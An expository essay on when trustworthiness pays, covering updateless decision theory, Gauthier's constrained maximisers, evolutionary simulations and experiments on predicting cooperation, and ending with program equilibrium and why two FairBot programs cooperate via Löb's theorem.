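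## How accurate must the prediction be for trustworthiness to pay?

An updateless agent returns her old friend's money only if her policy made enough difference to whether he trusted her. The difference required depends on what his trust is worth to her and what it costs her to honour it.

### The threshold for one trustee

Let V be the value to the trustee of receiving the truster's help, and c the cost to her of honouring his trust. Let p be the probability that he trusts her if her policy is to honour, and q the probability that he trusts her if her policy is to betray. A policy of honouring is then worth p(V − c) on average, and a policy of betraying is worth qV. Honouring is the better policy when

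p(V − c) > qV.

Dividing both sides by pV gives

q/p < 1 − c/V.

The right-hand side is the fraction of the benefit she keeps after honouring. For the hitchhiker, V is $1,000,000 and c is $1,000, so q/p must be below 0.999. She should pay even a driver who rescues 50% of payers and 49.9% of non-payers, since paying is worth $499,500 on average and not paying is worth $499,000. A borrower who gains $120 from a loan and pays back $100 keeps only a sixth of the benefit, so her q/p must be below one sixth.

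If the truster is equally good at recognising both kinds of people, his accuracy has to exceed V/(2V − c):

| Cost of honouring, as a share of V | q/p must be below | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the hitchhiker) | 0.999 | 50.03% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 52.6% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 83.3% (the borrower) | 0.167 | 85.7% |

The ratio of q to p can matter more than the gap between them. Suppose one lender accepts 90% of people who would repay and 20% of people who would default, while a stricter lender accepts 60% and 9%. The first lender's decisions depend more on the borrower's policy, because the gap is 70 percentage points for the first lender and 51 for the second. But a borrower who faces lenders like the first makes more on average by defaulting ($24, against $18 for repaying), while one who faces lenders like the second makes more by repaying ($12, against $10.80 for defaulting).

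If the truster always helps people who would honour his trust, p is 1, and the chance of catching a would-be betrayer has to exceed c/V, which is one in a thousand for the hitchhiker and five in six for the borrower. *Translucent Players* (2014) uses a similar assumption to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Each player believes that if she intends to cooperate and then decides to deviate, another player may detect this and stop cooperating too.

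### Gauthier's translucent cooperators

The hitchhiker pays only after she has had her ride, so she can't be exploited. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player is both truster and trustee, so a trustworthy player can lose by trusting the wrong person. Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects her partners to cooperate and expects to do at least as well as if everyone pursued their own interests separately. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself, given what he expects others to do.

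Gauthier at first assumed that people could tell these two types apart with certainty. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) reports in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that Gauthier introduced translucency after Parfit pointed out this assumption. Translucent people can read one another better than chance but sometimes make mistakes.

Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained*, restates the resulting model. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who cooperate get u″ each, and two who do not get u′ each, where u″ is larger than u′ and both lie between 0 and 1. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, m the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet. Their expected utilities are:

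- Constrained maximiser: u′ + rm(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)eu′
- Straightforward maximiser: u′ + re(1 − u′)

Both start from u′, which they get if nobody cooperates. The constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ whenever she meets someone like herself and they recognise each other, and loses u′ whenever someone exploits her. The straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ whenever he exploits someone. Setting the first expression above the second and dividing by re(u″ − u′) gives the condition for constrained maximisation to pay:

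m/e > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

The first term is the reciprocal of the single trustee's threshold. If we measure gains relative to u′, then V is 1 − u′, c is 1 − u″, and the term equals V/(V − c). The second term accounts for the loss from having to trust others, and it grows as cooperators become rarer.

With u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, the condition reduces to m/e > 1 + 1/r. The last column shows how often cooperators must recognise each other if exploiters succeed in one in ten meetings.

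| Share of cooperators (r) | m/e must exceed | m must exceed, if e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 11 | Impossible |
| 1% | 101 | Impossible |

Gauthier (1986) concluded that constrained maximisers can expect to do better if there are enough of them and they are reasonably good at recognising who is one and who isn't. He had earlier claimed more strongly that any chance of successful cooperation was enough to give them the advantage. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this earlier claim, because the chance must also be high enough to outweigh the losses from exploitation. It adds that each player's ability to read others has to be common knowledge. A cooperator who can read her partner perfectly still has to know whether he can read her, since he will cooperate only if he recognises her as a cooperator.

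The required accuracy also depends on how the partners divide the gains. If a constrained maximiser accepts a poor bargain that gives her 0.4 for cooperating instead of 2/3, m/e has to exceed 15 instead of 3 in an evenly split population. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, points out that the argument from translucency supports being trustworthy in exchanges but does not yet support insisting on fair ones. Gauthier thought it rational to refuse unfair terms, because nobody has a reason to demand an unfairly large share in a society whose members would refuse it. But each member can gain by quietly accepting unfair deals while the others' refusals deter greedy partners. Koons's remedy is to deal only with people who refuse unfair terms and are equally strict about their own partners. This makes the arrangement stable in his examples, but a truster then has to know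 whom his partner would deal with, as well as whether she would keep her word.

### When the other people are choosing too

Gauthier's formula takes the share of cooperators, r, as given. A person who joins an established population can do the same, because her own choice hardly changes r. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argues that the case for constrained maximisation works only for someone like her, a single reasoner among people who follow simple rules. He first improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, which could happen when one cooperator recognises another who fails to recognise her. He then considers two rational people who are both choosing how to behave, and finds that both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

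The example with u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3 shows the difficulty. If m is 0.6 and e is 0.2, constrained maximisation does better than straightforward maximisation only if more than half the population practises it. If 80% do, a constrained maximiser expects 0.48 and a straightforward one 0.44. If 20% do, they expect 0.32 and 0.36. A population choosing all at once could therefore settle on either disposition. Each person has to guess what the others will choose, and their choices depend on similar guesses about her. Better detection lowers the share at which constrained maximisation becomes the better choice, but people still can't tell from it which outcome to expect.

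Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if someone does not regard other people's dispositions as independent of her own. An updateless agent may well be in this position. If she thinks everyone else will reason as she does, she compares a population where everyone is a constrained maximiser, in which she expects 0.53, with one where no one is, in which she expects 0.33. She therefore chooses constrained maximisation, and would do so for any m above zero. This answers Franssen's objection for people who do reason alike, but most trusters and trustees have much less reason to assume that they do.

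Gauthier also assumed that cooperators would exclude any straightforward maximiser they recognised. Sobel describes a three-person dilemma in which they would not. Row and Column are constrained maximisers, and both know that Level is not. Row expects 3 if he and Column cooperate while Level takes advantage of them, but each player gets only 2 if nobody cooperates. Row cannot safely defect too, because Column would expect only 1 from cooperating alone and would stop cooperating. Level can defect openly and has no reason to become a constrained maximiser, even though the others recognise his disposition perfectly, because they still gain by cooperating without him.

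Uzan-Milofsky raises a practical version of the same problem. An athlete who suspects one competitor of taking steroids cannot take them against that competitor and stay clean against the rest. It is also not obvious how anyone could stop a tax evader from using a road or a lighthouse, or what that would cost. Exclusion is easier for the driver in the desert, who can drive on if he distrusts the hitchhiker.

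### A few causal agents in an updateless majority

Gauthier's cooperators need to recognise one another. Updateless agents can sometimes cooperate without this recognition, because their decisions depend on the same reasoning. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists a puzzle that results from this. Agents meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and a few unidentified causal agents do better than the updateless majority.

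Suppose 99% of the population is updateless and the payoffs are again 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An updateless agent knows that the other updateless agents will do whatever she does. Each expects 0.99 × 2/3 = 0.66 if they all cooperate and 1/3 if they all defect, so they cooperate. A causal agent defects and expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/3 = 0.993. In Gauthier's terms, m and e are both 1, because the updateless agents cooperate with everyone. Their ratio is therefore 1, but cooperators need a ratio of at least 2 to do better than exploiters.

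The causal agent benefits from being different, and any agent whose decision was independent of the majority's could gain in the same way. An updateless agent who knew that nobody else's choice depended on hers would defect too. The example still weakens one of the main arguments for being updateless, that causal agents would replace their own theory if they could, because a causal agent in this population who could secretly rewrite herself would have no reason to do so.

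The updateless majority might try to discourage causal agents by refusing to cooperate whenever any are present. This could influence a designer deciding which kind of agent to build, but not a process that produces causal agents at random. If more successful agents leave more descendants, the causal agents multiply until they are half the population. At that point, cooperating is worth no more than 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 to an updateless agent, and cooperation ends.

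### What evolves when agents can read each other

Even a modest ability to read others can change this result. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates a population split equally among agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT), unconditional cooperators, and defectors, who behave as causal agents would. The payoffs (10, 7, 4 and 1) are those used above on a different scale. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its partner's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents work out that they should cooperate only with partners who appear to follow FDT. In the first generation they average 6.8 points, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators.

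Topper simulated this with 10,000 agents. After each generation, 1% reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed type at random. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. The FDT agents began to take over when the signal was right about 65% of the time.

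We can roughly recover that figure from the payoffs. An agent that cooperates loses 3 points and gives its partner 6. An FDT agent who sees the FDT signal therefore gains by cooperating only if the chance that its partner follows FDT and has read it correctly is above 50%. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, the signal must be right about 64% of the time.

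FDT also took over in all six runs with randomly chosen payoffs. When defectors started with a large majority, FDT took over more slowly, and only if agents randomly changing type kept adding new FDT agents. Topper concludes that FDT never does worse than causal decision theory in this environment and that causal agents cannot invade an FDT population.

That conclusion depends on how the FDT agents choose. Suppose the signal shows only whether a partner is updateless or causal, and is right 90% of the time. With 99% of the population updateless, the two policies compare as follows:

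| Policy of the updateless agents | Their average | Causal agents' average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only with partners who look updateless | 6.67 | 4.59 |
| Cooperate with everyone | 6.94 | 9.94 |

An agent who compares whole policies, as UDT1.1 does, prefers to cooperate with everyone, because so many of the partners who look causal are updateless agents she has misread. This policy has the best expected result for her at the time, but it lets causal agents spread until they make up 10% of the population. Above that level, updateless agents do better by cooperating only with partners who look updateless, and the causal agents decline again. Topper's agents avoid this cycle because they choose their response to each signal separately, as UDT1 does. They defect against anyone who looks causal, which lowers their own average payoff but keeps causal agents from invading.

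Topper also simulated the problem with two transparent boxes, which has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. With a large reward of 10,000, a small one of 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time, FDT quickly took over. When he drew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, with accuracy always above one half, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs, the lowest accuracy among them being 68.9%. He infers that people benefit from being cooperative if others are modestly better than chance at judging trustworthiness and treat trustworthy people modestly better. This holds when people give up little by honouring trust compared with what they gain from being trusted, but the borrower would need a much better judge. The simulation also leaves out the truster's interests. The predictor loses nothing by giving the large reward to the wrong person, whereas a driver who kept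 rescuing people who didn't pay would eventually stop.

Like real trusters, the agents in Janssen's (2008) *Evolution of cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* can decline to play and can learn which of a partner's visible features are signs of trustworthiness. They start without a reliable signal. Cooperative agents evolve in this model even with substantial rates of mutation and error.

### Better disguise and better detection

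The signals in these models cost nothing, but in practice trusters spend time and money judging people. Suppose a lender can find out for $2 whether a borrower would repay, and loses $100 on each default. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 2% of applicants would default. If nearly everyone is honest, lenders stop checking and defaulting becomes profitable. A borrower who gains $120 and owes $100 does better by repaying only if more than five in six lenders check. Defaults and checks therefore tend towards a balance, or cycle around one, in which about 2% of applicants would default and about five in six lenders check. Cheaper checks would reduce the share of applicants who would default, but not to zero.

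People who deal with each other repeatedly can save some of this effort. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025) examines what an individual gains by trusting, given the risk, and models trust as a reduction in monitoring, which takes effort. Someone who monitors less is less likely to notice if her partner changes.

Suppose a betrayer could also invest in a perfect disguise, which costs s and wins trust as often as an honest person does. Betraying in disguise is then worth pV − s and honouring is worth pV − pc, so the disguise is worth buying only if it costs less than pc, the average cost of being trustworthy. For the hitchhiker facing a driver who is right 99% of the time, that is $990. If a course in convincing lying cost more than that, she would do better to become someone who pays. Small favours are therefore better protected than large debts,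 because a disguise at a given price is more likely to be worth buying when more is owed.

Gauthier thought cooperators had good reason to get better at reading others. On Uzan-Milofsky's account of his argument, if everyone gets better at it, m rises and e stays the same, so cooperation becomes more attractive. But this leaves out that exploiters may also get better at deceiving. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) confirmed that people predict one another's choices better than chance after a brief meeting. However, *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* found that people who intended to defect were better at winning others' confidence than their victims were at detecting them.

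Some betrayers need no disguise. Goodman, who studies human evolution at Cambridge, models "covert mimics", who cooperate in most situations but may defect when nobody can detect it. He warns that cooperation may survive in a population only because its free riders have had no opportunity to defect. A borrower with a perfect record who has never had a safe chance to default is in the same position. A lender who spent more on studying her past conduct would not change q.

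## How well do people predict each other's trustworthiness?

People who have just met can predict each other's choices somewhat better than chance, though much less well than the driver in the hitchhiker's story. The source of that accuracy matters to a trustee. A truster can be right about most people by knowing how people usually behave, and right about a particular person by knowing her record. He resembles the predictor in Newcomb's problem only if he picks up on something that would have been different if she had been going to decide differently. Only then does her policy make p, her chance of being trusted if she would honour his trust, different from q, her chance if she would betray it.

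People can predict very accurately how often others in general will cooperate. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had each participant play a prisoner's dilemma once, in one of four versions that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 23% in the version with the lowest payoff to 60% in the version with the highest, and participants' beliefs about these rates were close to the truth. But a truster who relies on such rates treats honest and dishonest partners alike, so p equals q and a selfish trustee has no reason to honour his trust.

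### Half an hour with a stranger

In 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan published the classic test of whether people can do better than this. They brought 99 people to a laboratory in groups of three. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, and could make promises that nobody would enforce. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. After talking, each person forecast what the other two would do, and these 198 forecasts were right more often than chance would explain.

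Sparks and colleagues combined that experiment with two later replications and three studies of their own, in which people talked for between 10 and 30 minutes. The six studies had 702 participants, who made 1,368 forecasts. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19, meaning that the odds of a forecaster predicting cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was going to cooperate as when the partner was not. The hitchhiker's driver, who is right 99% of the time, has an odds ratio of 9,801. The predictor Critch imagined, who sees through people 10% of the time and otherwise guesses, has an odds ratio of 1.5, so ordinary strangers predict better than he does.

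We can turn the odds ratio into a limit on how much a selfish trustee should be willing to give back. Suppose a truster helps exactly those people he expects to cooperate. If R is the odds ratio, honouring his trust is the better policy when its cost c, as a share of the benefit V, satisfies

c/V < (1 − 1/R) × (1 − q).

With R at 2.19, this gives:

| Would-be betrayers he trusts (q) | Would-be honourers he trusts (p) | Honouring pays if it costs less than |
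|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 43% of V |
| 50% | 69% | 27% of V |
| 80% | 90% | 11% of V |

A hitchhiker who owes a thousandth of what she gained should therefore pay even if her driver is no better a judge than these students. A borrower who has to return five sixths of her gain should default, because the share worth returning cannot exceed 54%, however suspicious the lender is. The experiments' own games are nearly as unfavourable to honesty. With the 1993 payoffs, cooperating costs half of what a player gains by winning her partner's cooperation. Even before counting her own risk of trusting the wrong person, honesty would be worthwhile only if forecasters were fooled by fewer than 8% of defectors. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reached a similar conclusion from data on actual earnings. Players predicted one another better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than those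 who cooperated on condition that others did.

The 95% confidence interval for the 2.19 figure runs from 1.34 to 3.57, which puts the limit in the middle row of the table anywhere between 13% and 36%. The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. One of the three new studies, which had the largest conversation groups, found no accuracy. In the study with the highest accuracy of the three, an odds ratio of 4.0, players would learn what their partners had done. Some of that accuracy may come from spotting who cares about reputation, which is already a reason to cooperate under CDT.

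### Small talk

In all six studies, people knew about the game while they talked. A player who had already decided to defect therefore had something to hide, and her partner may have detected the lie. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students who had never met chatted for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three, and only then learned that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. In each game, a player could keep $3 or pass it to the partner, in which case the experimenters doubled it.

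The students cooperated in 136 of 206 decisions. They also guessed whether their partners had cooperated, were paid $1 for each correct guess, and were right 109 times. Given how often they guessed each option, chance alone would have made them right 108 times. Someone who hadn't heard the conversation and guessed "cooperate" every time would have been right 136 times.

The students seem to have based their guesses mainly on their own choices. In 177 of 204 cases, a student's guess about a partner matched what the student had just done to that partner. They chose before they guessed, so some may have been justifying their choices. After Manson and colleagues controlled for the students' own choices, students expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring psychopathic traits. People who watched the conversations on video did little better. Viewers who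 did not know about the game in advance got 228 guesses right out of 409, against 210 expected by chance, and viewers who did know got 213 out of 411, against 207.

Students who grew up in wealthier areas cooperated more, and students of all backgrounds cooperated more with attractive partners. A truster who knew this could predict cooperation better than chance. But a trustee cannot change where she grew up by adopting a better policy, so the truster's extra accuracy would give her no reason to honor his trust.

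The hitchhiker's case falls between the two kinds of experiment. She knows about the payment when the driver questions her, so he can look for a lie. But if she sincerely intends to pay and later changes her mind, he has no lie to detect. The small-talk result suggests that strangers are bad at predicting a decision the other person has not begun to make.

Evolutionary theory also gives a general reason to expect signs of trustworthiness to be unreliable. *Can we see inside?* (2013) starts from the theory's prediction that visible traits should reveal how people will act in coordination games, but not in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. This is because people who want to coordinate gain by being read correctly, while a defector gains by being mistaken for a cooperator.

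### Promises on paper

A truster who cannot see the trustee may still have her promise to rely on. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested how reliable such promises are in a trust game at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The truster could stay out, which gave both players $5 ($7 in some sessions), or go in. If he went in, the trustee could either take $14 and leave him with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave him $12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. A truster who got nothing therefore never knew whether she had betrayed him. In some sessions, the trustee could first send him a handwritten message.

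Letting trustees send messages to trusters raised the share of trustees who chose to roll from 44% to 67% in the $5 sessions and from 25% to 49% in the $7 sessions. Messages from trusters to trustees had no such effect. Charness and Dufwenberg classed 48 of the trustees' messages as promises. Of those 48 trustees, 38 rolled, compared with 14 of the 43 who sent no promise. Trusters acted on the promises, trusting 38 of the 48 trustees who made one and 16 of the 43 who didn't.

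Trusters, however, showed no sign of being able to tell a sincere promise from a false one. The published totals imply that they trusted 30 of the 38 people who kept their promises and 8 of the 10 who broke them, so p is 79% and q is 80%. Ten broken promises are too few to rule out a modest ability to detect false promises. In the $5 sessions, a selfish trustee gained $5 by honouring trust and $9 by betraying it, so her best policy, updateless or not, was to promise and then betray.

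Most of the people who promised did not do this. Charness and Dufwenberg propose that people feel guilty when they let others down, in proportion to what they think the others expected. If so, trusters are predicting a choice that depends partly on what trustees think is expected of them. Suppose a trustee's guilt feels as bad as losing 80 cents for each dollar by which she disappoints the truster, who expects $10 on average if he is sure that she will roll. She gains $4 by betraying him, so she rolls if she thinks he put the chance of her rolling above one half. Consistent with this account, in the $5 sessions with messages from trustees, those who rolled thought on average that trusters had put the chance of rolling at 73%, against 45% among those who did not roll. Causation might run the other way, if people who have decided to roll assume that everyone expected it.

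The evidence on the details is mixed:

- *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, to remove any wish to impress a bystander, and got statistically indistinguishable results.
- Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, allowed trustees to send only a bare, ready-made promise. People then behaved much as they did with no messages, so the words people choose for themselves seem to do much of the work.
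- Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, designed an experiment to separate guilt over disappointed expectations from a wish to keep one's word. He found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people value keeping promises for its own sake.

On either account, the trustee keeps her promise because of something she feels when the time comes, and an agent with the same feelings who follows causal decision theory would keep it too. If guilt is the cause, the truster's forecast also influences her choice, unlike the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem. A truster who visibly expects her to keep her promise makes betrayal more painful for her, and so helps to make his forecast true.

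### The limits of small stakes

In the games from 1993 and 2006, nobody could gain more than $4 by betraying a partner. Someone who gives up $4 to avoid feeling guilty might not give up $4,000, and a judge who can recognise the first kind of decency may not be able to recognise the second. "Covert mimics", who cooperate until they have a safe and profitable chance to defect, would look honest in nearly all of these experiments. Higher stakes would also make both sides try harder. A lender deciding on a large loan checks more carefully than a student guessing for a dollar, but a fraudster also prepares more carefully than a student hoping to make an extra dollar. The small games don't show which effect would be larger.

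Small stakes also make it hard to rule out ordinary prudence as the reason people behave well. Sparks and colleagues doubt that students who have just spent half an hour talking to others from the same university treat the game as an isolated event, whatever the experimenters promise. Behaving well costs a dollar or two, so even a slight chance of meeting again could justify it.

Charness and Dufwenberg's trustees also differed from the hitchhiker in when they chose. To get an answer from every trustee, the experimenters asked each one to decide what she would do if trusted, before she knew whether the truster had trusted her. The hitchhiker decides after she knows she has been rescued, and that knowledge leads an evidential agent to refuse to pay. The experiment therefore cannot show how many people would honor someone's trust once they knew they had benefited from it.

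The largest gap in the evidence concerns Soares's condition that the same person would have given different signs if she had been going to act differently. A correlation between forecasts and choices does not establish this. An experimenter could test it by teaching a randomly chosen half of the participants the causal argument for defecting, letting everyone talk, and checking whether partners' forecasts of the taught participants changed along with those participants' choices. None of the experiments above did this.

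### Helping without asking the price

People also judge one another by *how* they decide. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses a model called the envelope game to explain, for example, why we warm to a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper and are wary of one who first asks how many pages it has.

In each round the trustee receives an envelope that states how much she would gain by betraying the truster. She can open it or leave it closed, and then honours or betrays. The truster sees whether she looked as well as what she did, and decides whether to continue. Let a be what she gets in each round by honouring, L and H what she gets by betraying when the temptation is low or high, h the chance that it is high, and w the chance of another round if the truster continues. Honouring without looking can be stable if

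a/(1 − w) ≥ (1 − h)L + hH,

while honouring after looking can be stable only if

a/(1 − w) ≥ H.

Suppose a trustee gains $1 each round she honours trust, and the chance of another round is 80%, so the whole relationship is worth $5 to her. Betraying pays $2 four times in five and $12 the fifth time. If she always looks at the payoff from betrayal before choosing, she will betray when it is $12, because that is more than $5, but if she never looks, she compares $5 with an average of $4 and stays honest. If the truster gains $1 when she honours and loses $5 when she betrays, he loses an average of 20 cents a round by trusting someone who is honest only when the temptation is low.

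Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that started with random mixtures of strategies, with successful strategies spreading. Some populations settled on honouring without looking, while others settled on constant betrayal and refusal to deal, which is always a possible outcome of the game. Nobody in these simulations has to reason about envelopes, so the result could explain why it feels wrong to check what you would give up by honouring someone's trust.

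A trustee who leaves the envelope closed acts on the same probabilities that an updateless agent would use even after opening it. The updateless agent could read "$12", give that amount no more weight than she did before, and still honour the truster's trust. But a truster who can see only that she looked cannot tell her from someone looking for a good moment to betray him. She would therefore do better to leave the envelope closed so that he can trust her, even though looking would not change what she does.

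In the envelope game, the reason to be honest comes from future rounds, so a causal agent can act on it too. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the idea to a single encounter with four stages. There too, a player who doesn't look at the payoffs shows others that a large temptation will not sway her, which makes her a more attractive partner.

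#### Do people really reward it?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) used two economic games in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. In one, participants chose whether to find out the exact cost of helping before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. People calculated less when they knew that others could observe them, and observers trusted those who helped without calculating more than those who calculated first.

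A later test weakens this evidence. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments with samples on average 3.5 times as large as the originals, and 14 replicated. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the 2016 study among the failures. Holzmeister and colleagues retested only one result from each paper and warn that the outcome need not carry over to the paper's other results. Still, in the 12 failed replications, the new effects averaged about a twentieth of the original size or less.

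The related claim that people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly is also poorly supported. Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated the original experiment in many laboratories. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those under pressure contributed about 10 percentage points more, compared with 15 in the original. But excluding people who missed the deadline can distort the comparison, since slow deciders may differ from quick ones in other ways. Overall, the results were consistent with time pressure having no effect. If so, hurrying people would not make them more generous, even though those who help quickly may already be more generous than others.

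Observers may have reason to favour strict rules even when the sacrifice involved isn't hidden from them. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) models people who choose partners by watching whether they contribute to a group effort, sometimes in circumstances that would excuse them. A contribution wins trust because it shows that the person will make a sacrifice, regardless of how much good it does. When loyalty is in doubt, observers may demand that even people with a legitimate excuse show their loyalty by making a sacrifice.

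#### The price of being seen to calculate

Suppose a favour is worth $100 to a trustee. Returning it usually costs her $10, but one time in twenty it costs $300. If she always returns the favour without checking the cost, she pays $24.50 on average and keeps $75.50. If 70% of people trust someone like that, her policy is worth about $53 per encounter. If she checks, and returns the favour only when the cost is $10, she keeps $90.50 on average each time someone trusts her. Checking is then the better policy as long as at least 59% of people still trust her. She should therefore give up checking only if being seen to calculate lowers the share of people who trust her by about 12 percentage points or more, and after the failed replication nobody can say with confidence that it does.

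If she could check without anyone noticing, her policy would be worth $63, and UDT would recommend checking. The argument for not calculating therefore applies only to calculating that trusters can detect. The worst policy is to check openly and then honour every time, because she bears the full cost and still looks like someone who might not have honoured.

An agent who honours trust for updateless reasons risks ending up in that position. According to a theory that Manson and colleagues describe, moral emotions such as sympathy both make people cooperate and produce displays that are hard to fake. Someone who honours trust because she has compared policies may give none of these displays, so trusters who rely on them would have difficulty telling her from a would-be betrayer. She can reduce the problem by comparing policies in advance, as UDT allows. Then she only needs to recognise which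 situation she is in, and she can answer as promptly as someone who never thought of betraying.

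## What changes when agents can read or simulate each other?

People can show others very little of how they decide, but a computer program's code can be read in full. Dai began with a case in which neither program can see the other's code. In the comments below *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he imagined that Omega asks two people to each design an AI. The AIs first face some challenges alone, such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each designer receives her own AI's total score.

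Suppose that in the last game both AIs get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and that if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Dai did not think it irrational for people to defect in a single game like this. If he was right, the designers should want their AIs to defect too. Whatever the other AI does, a designer gets one point less if her AI cooperates, and her choice of program cannot influence code that someone else wrote without seeing hers. But two AIs that run an updateless algorithm might cooperate, since each could reason that the other will do the same. Each designer would therefore want to add an exception to the algorithm for this game.

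Dai thought a good decision theory should not need exceptions. He tentatively suggested a different rule, under which the AI does what its creator would want. It imagines that its creator had time to write down the best output for every possible input, and it returns the entry for the input it has received. This AI pays in counterfactual mugging, because its creator would have wanted that when writing the code, but it defects in the hidden-code game. Dai was unsure how the rule related to his updateless algorithm. One difference is that under the creator's rule, the AIs cooperate only if the two *designers* reason so alike that each can treat the other's choice as following her own.

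### Program equilibrium

The designers can also exchange code before the game, so that each program receives the other's source code as input. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither designer could do better by replacing only her own program. His 2004 example was a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and trace it to two papers from the 1980s. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each. A designer who submits anything else makes the other CliqueBot defect and earns at most 1, so neither designer has a reason to switch. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, because neither designer gains by cooperating with a program that always defects.

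A designer who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can accept all of this. The opponent reads her program before acting, so her choice of program causes the opponent's choice of action. This gives her an ordinary causal reason to submit a cooperative program, a reason she lacked when the code was hidden.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, imagines two cooperative programs running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither output has a causal effect on the other, so from a causal point of view, either program would score an extra point by printing "defect" at the end. The hitchhiker is in the same position once she reaches town. Critch replies that the extra point was never available, because a program that printed "defect" would have had different code, and the opponent would have read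 that code instead. So the designer has a causal reason to write a program that cooperates, but the program's final step of printing "cooperate" makes sense only if one evaluates the whole policy.

CliqueBot is a poor model of trustworthiness because it responds to how a program is written rather than what it does. If two designers each write a CliqueBot, but one adds a comment or uses another language, both programs defect. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

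### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Most people expect both programs to defect, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has any instruction to go first. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, at first none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

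1. Suppose that a proof of A exists.
2. Each FairBot is looking for a proof that the other cooperates. A proof of A supplies one, so both searches succeed.
3. Both FairBots then cooperate, so A is true.
4. These steps use only facts about the two programs' code, so the proof system can carry them out itself. It can therefore prove the statement "if A is provable, then A is true".
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", it can also prove A.
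6. So a proof of A exists, both searches find it, and both FairBots cooperate.

The fifth step is the surprising one. The first four seem to show only that the programs would cooperate *if* there were a proof, and Löb's theorem turns this into an actual proof. It does so using a self-referential sentence Ψ, defined as "if Ψ is provable, then A is true". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences in arithmetic.

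Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of A. By step 4, if A is provable, then A is true. So if Ψ is provable, A is true. This is what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ. Since Ψ is provable, A is true, and writing out this reasoning in full gives the proof that the FairBots are searching for.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages or somewhat different proof systems. The argument requires only that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

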